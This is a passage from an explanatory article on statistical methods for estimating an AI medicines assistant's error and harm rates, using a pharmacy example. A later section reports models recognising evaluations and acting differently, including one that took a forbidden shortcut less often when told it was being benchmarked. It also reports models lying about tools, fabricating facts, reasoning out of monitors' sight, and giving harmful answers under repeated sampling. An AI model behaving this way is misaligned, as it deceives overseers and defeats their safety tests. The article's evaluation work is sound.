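If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 answers is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Batches of 10,000 answers contain exactly one failure on average, but some contain two or more and 37% contain none. Over the pharmacy's 50,000 answers, the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%.

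The chance of at least one failure depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose they come in groups of ten, because ten customers ask about the same recalled medicine and all get the same wrong answer. The average is still one failure in 10,000 answers, but the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 answers falls to about 10%. Grouping therefore matters for estimating the chance of a year without an incident, but not for estimating the average total number of injuries.

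The AI Act's definition of risk does not specify what counts as one occurrence of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) compares this ambiguity to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. The forecast could mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar past days, that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case rain by nightfall is almost certain, or that rain is certain but over only 40% of the region. Similarly, an AI system may be very unlikely to cause harm in a given interaction but almost certain to cause harm in at least one interaction during the year. The difference is greatest for small harms that many people suffer often, such as the effect of each social media post on a user's mood.

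Because the Act leaves much of the assessment to providers and to the organisations that use their systems, Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks the interpretation that puts its product in a lower class. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This needn't be a heavy burden, because a vendor that publishes its rate per answer, the expected number of answers and what it knows about grouping gives buyers most of the information they need to work out the other estimates.

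### Twelve false answers in 1,000

With the event defined as "a pharmacist grades the answer false", the test gives a rate of 1.2%, or 12 false answers in 1,000. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%. If the true rate were at the upper limit, a test of this size would produce 12 or fewer false answers only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the lower limit, the test would produce 12 or more only 2.5% of the time. Over many tests, this method gives intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but saying that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it also requires a prior.

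For the 40,000 questions about adults that the pharmacy expects, the interval corresponds to between 250 and 830 false answers a year, with a central estimate of 480. This uncertainty also weakens the comparison with the rival product that gave 20 false answers. If both products had a true rate of 1.6% and their errors were independent, their counts would still differ by eight or more nearly one time in five. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many questions.

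### No severe errors in 1,000

None of the 12 false answers was severely harmful. How high could the true rate of severe errors be without making such a clean test surprising? If the rate is p, a single answer avoids severe error with probability 1 − p, and n independent answers all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the p at which a clean test has only a 5% chance:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
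2. n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3, taking natural logarithms of both sides
3. log(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 answers it gives 0.3%, which still allows 150 severely harmful answers in 50,000 a year, even if questions about children are no riskier than the rest. Software sometimes gives a slightly higher limit. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that its program leaves 2.5% above the limit, as in an ordinary two-sided interval, even though with no failures the lower limit is zero and nothing can be left out below it. This would raise the pharmacy's limit to 0.37%.

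As keyhole surgery spread, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of appendix and gall bladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, drug regulators expect the same calculation for side effects that did not appear in a trial. The review also notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

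The upper limit partly protects against another form of risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues describe. A company that reports only observed frequencies has a reason to collect little data, because a harm that nobody has seen gets a probability of zero. If one answer in 1,000 is severely harmful, a test of 20 questions has a 98% chance of missing the problem, and a test of 5,000 has a chance below 1%. Reporting the upper limit gives the company a reason to test more, because the limit is still 14% after 20 clean answers and more clean answers would lower it.

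The rule also gives the test size a claim requires. To support a severe error rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the vendor needs 30,000 answers without a severe error. At this pharmacy, a rate of 1 in 50,000 would mean one severe error a year. To support a rate below that, the vendor needs 150,000 answers without a severe error, equal to three years of the pharmacy's questions.

### How much the prior decides

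A Bayesian starts with a distribution over possible rates and updates it with the test results. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a ÷ (a + b). After r failures in n trials it becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r), so the prior acts like a + b earlier trials, of which a were failures.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the choice of prior matters a great deal when nobody has seen a failure. Two popular priors are supposed to represent ignorance: the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5). With 12 failures in 1,000 they give almost the same average rate, 1.30% and 1.25%. With no failures they differ by a factor of two. A third prior in the table assumes that the owner has the record of an earlier version of the assistant, which gave one severely harmful answer in 10,000,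 and that she thinks this record applies fully to the new version:

| Prior | Average rate after 1,000 clean answers | 95% upper limit | Upper limit for 50,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.10% | 0.30% | 149 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.05% | 0.19% | 96 |
| Earlier version, Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.009% | 0.027% | 14 |

Every row uses the same new test. Someone who accepts the third row gets most of their confidence from the old version, and should ask whether the two versions are similar enough to justify it. But the ignorance priors are hardly neutral, because both put half their weight on rates above 50%, and nobody considering a medicines assistant thinks there is an even chance that most of its answers will be severely harmful.

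Winkler and colleagues prefer an informative prior that honestly reflects existing knowledge. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on X-rays, which caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The old agent caused about 15 per 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, 12 times the old agent's known rate. They instead choose a prior with the old agent's rate as its mean and a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. This prior has only as much weight as data from 28 patients, but it lowers the upper limit to 0.11%.

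They also warn against using an upper limit as a cautious input to a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the rule-of-three limit was used as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% if the average rate from a prior that drew on experts' advice was used. The "conservative" limit made the danger look about three times smaller because a positive result is less worrying when false positives are more common. The owner would similarly underestimate the chance that a flagged answer is dangerous if she used an upper limit for the filter's false-alarm rate.

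### Failures too rare to sample

Most tests ask each question once, which can hide rare failures even on the questions in the test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always producing the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. These rare failures matter in use because people, such as a pharmacy's customers, ask the same questions many times.

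Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000, and the method also worked for hallucination. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which a pharmacy does not have. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a question could change its chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude,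 so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the rate for another.

Importance sampling helps with rare answers to known questions. For rare questions, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the questions that came closest to failure. They give each question an elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly drawn answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two questions may both have produced only good answers, but one may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion. The method has four steps:

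1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test question.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 questions, the top score stands for about one question in 1,000 and the tenth for about one in 100.
4. Extend the line to rarer questions, for example one in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

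The reason to expect a straight line is extreme value theory, a branch of statistics which shows that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of a few standard patterns. Once the highest elicitation probabilities are known or forecast, one can calculate the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the earlier formula with a separate chance for each question. The chance of at least one failure can be large even if no single question is dangerous.

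To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, on four Anthropic models. In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must include some very large misses. Many of these misses involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude.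 It also guessed too low 72% of the time, against 34% for the straight-line method, and guessing too low is more dangerous than guessing too high because it makes a developer feel safe.

In later work, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used the straight line to forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word, on real users' prompts labelled "toxic". The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the line may bend beyond the range of the test, and that the test may lack a rare kind of question that is common enough to appear in use. Suppose one question in 20,000 comes from someone who takes medicine after a transplant. A test of 1,000 questions will probably contain none of these, while the pharmacy can expect two or three a year. The ten highest scores then come from other people's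 questions, and drawing the line differently will not fix that. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, without extrapolating. They measure the length of a model's replies to random prompts, keep the prompts with the longest replies, generate similar prompts whose replies are at least as long, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of three stages, the final event has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 replies and only the access an ordinary customer has. But the prompts are strings of word fragments generated by a mathematical recipe, and the probability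 applies only to prompts generated that way. Eshra and colleagues say the result lets people compare models under the same conditions and is not an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Why testing alone cannot support extreme claims

Engineers met this problem decades earlier in aircraft software, where a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what one may conclude after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assume that failures occur at a constant unknown rate. For an observer who starts with a certain kind of complete ignorance about that rate, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

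R(t) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion requires first observing a billion, or about 114,000 years. Counting answers instead of hours, 1,000 answers without a severe error would give the pharmacy an even chance of another 1,000 and about a 2% chance of a full year, or 50,000 answers, without one. An observer with a strong prior can claim more, but the claim then rests almost entirely on the prior. In one of their examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million must have almost believed in the million before testing began.

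Littlewood and Strigini consider several other kinds of evidence for such a belief and find each too weak. If a company's methods have succeeded in all ten of its earlier projects, an observer with no other information should give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding. Running several independently written programs and comparing their outputs helps less than one would hope, because the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The same may well be true of a second AI model that checks the first. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining the evidence raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the strictest requirements.

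Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the basic message still stood. They said they had not set a fixed numerical limit, because what testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests practical, but the doubt had then shifted to whether the test equipment and the procedure for deciding whether an output is correct could be trusted. AI developers are in a similar position, because they can easily generate 150,000 medicine questions but would find it hard to have pharmacists grade the answers.

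Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect refuse to use probabilities for design faults, because they think doing so wastes effort and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about which safety practices work best are disagreeing about how often accidents will follow, which is a question about probability. They consider it a benefit of the method if the calculation shows that there is little reason for confidence in a system before it goes into use.

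### Graders, independence and the choice of questions

How much the clean result in the pharmacy's test can be trusted depends on how well the answers were graded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a trial reports none. If graders recognise only half of all severe errors, the upper limit on the rate of such errors after 1,000 clean answers doubles to 0.6%, or 300 a year. Graders can also mark true answers as false. A grader who does this 1% of the time would report about ten false answers in 1,000 from a perfect assistant, enough to account for most of the 12 in the test.

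Independence can fail in the test as well as in use. If the vendor had written 100 questions and reworded each ten times, and the assistant treated all ten versions alike, the test would contain only 100 independent trials. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 3% for severe errors instead of 0.3%. Since rewording sometimes changes a model's behaviour a great deal, the appropriate limit would probably lie between the two.

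Finally, the test questions have to resemble a random sample of the questions customers will ask. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) defines hallucination risk as the chance that a model's output contains a hallucination when the input comes from a stated distribution. Littlewood and Strigini likewise wrote that a program's reliability is specific to an environment, and they knew of no way to calculate it for one environment from tests in another. Another 100,000 questions about adults would narrow the pharmacy's interval of 0.6% to 2.1%, but the interval still wouldn't apply to questions about children.

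## Applying a measured rate to a new setting

A fifth of the pharmacy's questions will be about children, and the test had none. Such a difference between the inputs or conditions of a test and those of use is a distribution shift. As Gumaan points out, such a shift can change a model's hallucination rate even if the model itself stays the same. To estimate the rate in a new setting, one can split the questions into kinds and weight the rate for each kind by its share:

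overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here w is a kind's share of the questions, r is the rate of false answers to that kind, and the shares sum to one. For the pharmacy this gives

overall rate = 0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × (rate for children) = 0.96% + 0.2 × (rate for children)

The overall rate would be 0.96% if the assistant were never wrong about children and about 21% if it were always wrong about them. These rates correspond to 480 and 10,480 false answers a year. The test results are compatible with both extremes, although nobody expects either.

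She can also work backwards from the overall rate she would accept. If that rate is 2%, the rate for children has to be below (2% − 0.96%) ÷ 0.2, or 5.2%. Checking whether it is below 5.2% is easier than estimating the rate itself.

### What a pilot buys

Suppose she has a pharmacist grade the assistant's answers to 100 questions about children, and eight are false. The 95% interval for the children's rate runs from about 3.5% to 15%. Holding the adult rate fixed at 1.2%, the overall figures are:

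| Evidence about children | Overall rate | False answers a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96% to 21% | 480 to 10,480 |
| Assumed to match adults | 1.2% | 600 |
| Pilot, 8 false in 100 | 2.6% (1.7% to 4.0%) | 1,280 (830 to 2,000) |

Grading 100 answers has narrowed the range from 20 percentage points to a little over two. The best estimate has also more than doubled, and most of the expected false answers (800 of 1,280) now come from questions about children, which make up only a fifth of the total. Including the uncertainty in the adult rate as well widens the range only slightly, to roughly 1.6% to 4.2%.

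The range still includes 2%, so the pilot hasn't shown whether the product meets her limit. If she pays for more grading, she should choose questions about children. By the usual formula for the variance of a weighted average, grading one more question about children now reduces the variance of the overall estimate about 40 times as much as grading one more about adults.

The pilot doesn't help much with severe errors. Even if none of the eight false answers was dangerous, by the rule of three the severe error rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 answers, or 300 severe errors a year among 10,000 questions about children. The overall estimate also depends on the forecast that children will account for 20% of questions. If they account for 30%, the estimate rises to 3.2%. "Children" is also a broad category. A hundred questions about coughs and fevers would give her little idea of how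 the assistant handles a premature baby's dose, so she would do better to write down what parents ask at the counter for a few weeks and draw the pilot's questions from that record.

### Reweighting, distance bounds and conformal prediction

Statisticians have more general tools for a shift, and vendors may cite them. The simplest is reweighting, which uses the same idea as the weighted sum but applies it to each test question. One multiplies each result by how much more common that kind of question is in use than in the test:

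weight = (share in use) ÷ (share in test)

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 test questions were about painkillers and got two false answers, and the other 500 were about heart medicines and got ten. A clinic where 80% of questions are about heart medicines would weight the heart-medicine answers by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 and the painkiller answers by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Without new testing, it can estimate its rate of false answers as (2 × 0.4 + 10 × 1.6) ÷ 1,000, or about 1.7%.

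Reweighting works if the mix of questions has changed but the chance of a false answer to any particular question has not. It also requires every kind of question in use to appear in the test, preferably often. If the pharmacy's test had included a single question about a child, that answer would have had a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.001 = 200, and the estimate would have been about 1% or about 21% depending on whether that one answer was false. With no such question, the weight is 0.2 ÷ 0, which is undefined. A careless analyst might not notice, because software can still reweight the adult questions and print a figure.

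Another approach is to bound the change in the rate by how far apart the two sets of inputs are. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. One can calculate it by adding up the differences in share, ignoring their signs, and halving the total. If each question's chance of a false answer stays the same, then

|rate in use − rate in test| ≤ total variation distance

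If the adult questions match those in the test, the distance at the pharmacy is ½ × (|1 − 0.8| + |0 − 0.2|) = 0.2, so the rate in use is at most 21.2%. This bound is correct but slightly looser than the range the owner already worked out with the weighted sum, and it adds no information about children.

For free text, the distance between test questions and real ones is also hard to measure. If a trained classifier can tell them apart, the distance must be large, but if it can't, a better classifier might still succeed. This method therefore gives only a lower limit on the distance, which isn't enough because supporting a safety claim requires an upper limit.

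Conformal prediction is a different kind of tool, because it puts a guarantee on a set of possible answers instead of estimating an error rate. Suppose a vendor wants the assistant to reply to each dose question with a list of doses that contains the right one at least 95% of the time:

1. Give every candidate dose a strangeness score, for example a high score if the model considered it improbable.
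2. Collect 999 reference questions with known answers, and score the correct dose for each.
3. Sort these scores and take the 950th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new question, list every dose that scores at or below the cut-off.

The guarantee requires the new question to be exchangeable with the reference questions, meaning that shuffling the order of all 1,000 would not change their joint probability. The score of the new question's correct answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The guarantee does not require anyone to understand how the model works, and it still holds when the model predicts poorly, although the lists are then longer.

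Even when the condition holds, the 95% is an average. The lists would still average 95% at this pharmacy if they always contained the right dose for adults but contained it only 75% of the time for children. If all the reference questions are about adults, the condition fails and there is no guarantee for the pharmacy. For milder shifts, a weighted version restores the guarantee by counting each reference score in proportion to how much more common that kind of question is in use than in the reference set. If a new question is of a kind that never appears in the reference set, its weight far exceeds all the others, and the method returns a list of every possible dose, which correctly reflects the lack of relevant data.

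None of these methods helps with children, because two assistants could give identical answers about adults even if one were always right about children and the other always wrong. Both would have produced the same 12 false answers in 1,000, so no calculation on those results can distinguish them. Estimating the rate for children requires either new data or an assumption that connects the two groups. For example, if a pharmacist assumes that the rate for children is between one and ten times the adult rate, the overall rate is between 1.2% and 3.4%. This range depends on the pharmacist's judgement, so the vendor shouldn't present it as a test result.

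### How far measured rates move

The best evidence on how rates carry over comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares forecasts with what happened after release. One of its comparisons shows how much the choice of inputs can matter. GPT-5.4 produced unsafe violent content 16.9% of the time on prompts selected because they had caused earlier models to misbehave, but the rate in ordinary ChatGPT use was 13.7 per 100,000 turns, more than a thousand times lower.

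Hallucination rates differ almost as widely. The rate was 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA and 22% for o3 in ChatGPT with browsing, but Williams and colleagues' grader found "fabricated facts" in only 0.27% of GPT-5.2's turns in ChatGPT. These figures involve different models and different definitions of an error, so the setting explains only part of the hundredfold gap. Still, a buyer who saw only one of them would badly misjudge the others.

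A cleaner comparison keeps the model and the grader fixed. Williams and colleagues took real conversations that people had had with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies was the forecast, which they later compared with a sample of about 700,000 items from actual use. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns:

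| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49 | 15 | 35 |
| Using a search tool as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 2 | 35 |

The forecasts correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools. They also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but it rose by a fifth. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts did no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. They were more useful for the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In eight of those, the forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was.

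The error for fabricated facts was a factor of 2.5. An error of that size at the pharmacy would turn 2.6% into 6.5%, well outside the range of 1.7% to 4.0% that the owner calculated from her pilot. Her range accounts only for chance variation in a sample of 100. OpenAI also had a much easier forecast to make than she does, because it was forecasting for the same product a few months ahead and had an enormous number of real conversations to work from. OpenAI's sample also excluded business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, which is probably how a pharmacy assistant would reach the model.

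Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. They had five newer OpenAI models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these chats. The rates were typically within a factor of three of those in current use, which is surprisingly good for such old chats, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The method did much worse on six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, including fabricating facts. On a raw measure, the errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

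A medicines vendor could do something similar with questions from pharmacies that already use its assistant. If enough of those questions are about children, the owner may not need a pilot of her own. Replaying a very large number of questions will not make up for having too few about children.

### Tools, long conversations and updates

A new setting can differ in its technical setup as well as in the topics people ask about. Williams and colleagues found that the setup contributed more to their largest errors than what people asked. To separate the two, they had GPT-5.4 redo replies from its own conversations, which kept the questions the same. The rates still differed from those in use because the copy of the system did not handle the model or its tools in quite the same way as the real one. With a perfect copy, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5, compared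 with 21 for the calculator trick.

Tools are hard to copy because their results depend on the state of the world when the model uses them. For a coding agent, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a third model asked to pick the real session from a pair mistakenly chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to the network, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For the pharmacy, the equivalent question is whether the vendor tested the assistant with the same leaflet database that customers will use, including on days when the database is slow or unavailable.

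The length of test tasks also matters. After incidents with a model that works on its own for long periods, OpenAI paused its internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures. It concluded that a useful test should match real use in both the mix of tasks and their length. A test of single questions can't show whether an assistant that gets a child's weight wrong in its first answer will keep using the wrong weight in the next five.

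Customers will also change how they use the assistant. If it handles simple questions well, they may start asking harder ones or stop checking its answers with staff. The error rate could then rise without any change to the model. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions then. They suggest using the most recent conversations for forecasts. This is a reason for the owner to have a pharmacist grade a small random sample of answers every month.

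Sometimes the change of model matters more. The rate of lying about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, two models in the same series. So when the pharmacy's vendor replaces its model in March, the owner should ask for the test to be repeated, including the 100 questions about children.

### Models that recognise tests

A test can also go wrong because the model notices that it is being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. In the same work, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

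Conventional tests are easy to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from a test. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of conversations from every group of conventional tests, and 5.4% of those from real use. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style wording. The probability of being classified as a test differs by more than 93 percentage points between the two settings, so the total variation distance between them is at least 0.93. A bound based on that distance is useless here because it would allow the error rate to change by at least 93 percentage points.

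Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

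An experiment by a pseudonymous researcher suggests the opposite for a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when a sentence was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher spent a couple of days on the work and calls the results very tentative, but the newer model's nearly fivefold drop is large enough to take seriously.

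Developers seldom publish how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its test results, which outsiders would need to know to correct those results. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

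It is better to make the test harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, the detector classed 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as in real use. The owner can do this easily by sending the assistant questions in customers' own words, including spelling mistakes, through the same screen customers will use.

Some misbehaviour is also getting harder to grade. To decide whether a model lied or made a mistake, graders often read its written reasoning. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models it had tested earlier was about six minutes. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to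 monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This affects the count of false answers less than it would a count of lies, because a pharmacist can check a dose against a reference book without the model's reasoning.

### From false answers to harms

The discussion so far concerns the rate of false answers, which staff can recognise whatever their cause. But the owner can never be sure she has listed every harm that could follow from a false answer. A parent may give a child too much or too little of a medicine, or lose trust in the pharmacy and ignore good advice a year later.

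Some of the harms also depend on how many other organisations use the same model. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that when many organisations rely on one model, a single fault can disrupt them all, and the damage can be greater than the sum of the individual injuries. They count large-scale hallucination among such risks. Suppose that 500 pharmacies use the same assistant and it starts giving the same wrong dose for a common fever medicine. Each pharmacy might see only a few more false answers than usual, but together those answers could fill the region's children's hospitals. The 8% rate from the pilot would be the same whether the errors were unrelated or one error repeated across many pharmacies.

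Hacker and colleagues criticise the AI Act for linking systemic risk to the most advanced models, since a less advanced model built into enough services could cause the same kind of disruption. Their argument also applies to the way vendors report test results. A false-answer rate describes how the assistant performs on a given mix of questions, but the harm depends on who acts on the answers and how many others receive the same ones. The owner can expect about 800 false answers about children in a year, but she doesn't yet know how many parents will act on one before a pharmacist sees it.

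## Building an estimate from scenarios

The owner can estimate how much harm 800 false answers could do by breaking the path from a false answer to an injury into steps and assigning a probability to each. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). It is useful for accidents that nobody has seen, because people often have some experience of the individual steps.

### Event trees and fault trees

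An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each point where events could turn out well or badly. The owner's tree starts with a false answer about a child. She takes the 800 from her pilot, asks some customers whether they follow the assistant's advice (half say yes) and guesses the other chances:

| Step | Chance | Cases left per year |
|---|---|---|
| False answer about a child | | 800 |
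| Following it would be dangerous | 2% | 16 |
| No pharmacist corrects it | 10% | 1.6 |
| The parent follows it | 50% | 0.8 |
| The child suffers a severe injury | 5% | 0.04 |

That is one severe injury in 25 years, or about a 4% chance of at least one in the first year. She can use the other branches to check some of the guesses. The tree implies that pharmacists will correct about 14 dangerous answers a year, and staff can count those. If pharmacists correct 14 in the first month, she will know that dangerous answers are far more common than she assumed, probably before any child is harmed.

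A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the unwanted result, called the top event, back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Suppose the top event is "a dangerous answer goes uncorrected". This requires both a dangerous answer and a failed check, so an AND gate joins the two. The check fails if no pharmacist sees the answer or the pharmacist who sees it misses the error, so an OR gate joins those. If the causes are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate uses the same formula as the chance of at least one failure in a set of answers.

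If 6% of the answers never reach a pharmacist, and pharmacists miss 4% of the dangerous errors they do see, the check fails 1 − 0.94 × 0.96 of the time, or about 10%, which is the figure in the event tree. Analysts often combine the two methods this way, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree for each step that needs explaining.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first large-scale use of these trees was the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team that examined two American plants and treated them as representative of about 100. Meltdowns were too rare to count, but pumps, valves and switches had failed many times. The team used event trees to follow an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, through the success or failure of each safety system, and fault trees to estimate the chance that each system would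 fail.

The team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none. It estimated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people would happen about once in a million years across 100 reactors. The executive summary compared this to the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

The numbers drew heavy criticism, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. The group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that their error ranges were "greatly understated". It blamed thin data and poor statistics, among other things. It also found the study so hard to follow that outsiders could barely retrace the calculations, and complained that the executive summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its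 endorsement of the summary and said that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

Lewis's group thought the trees were sound and urged the NRC to use them more. The study had also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had worried about most. Two months after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. The accident made the study's ranking of dangers look a good deal better than its overall estimate, though one accident cannot confirm a ranking. PRA later became a standard part of nuclear regulation, with a benchmark of less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years.

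### PRA for AI

Rasmussen's team had a list of parts, each with a failure rate. A neural network has no such list, and Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that an AI system may find ways to fail that its designers never anticipated. They keep the pathways of the nuclear method but replace the list of parts with a list of the system's "aspects". These are its capabilities, its knowledge of risky subjects, its affordances (the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act) and the areas of life it can affect. An assessment then goes roughly as follows:

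1. Take one aspect at a time. Imagine it at the highest level that is plausible for this system, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible.
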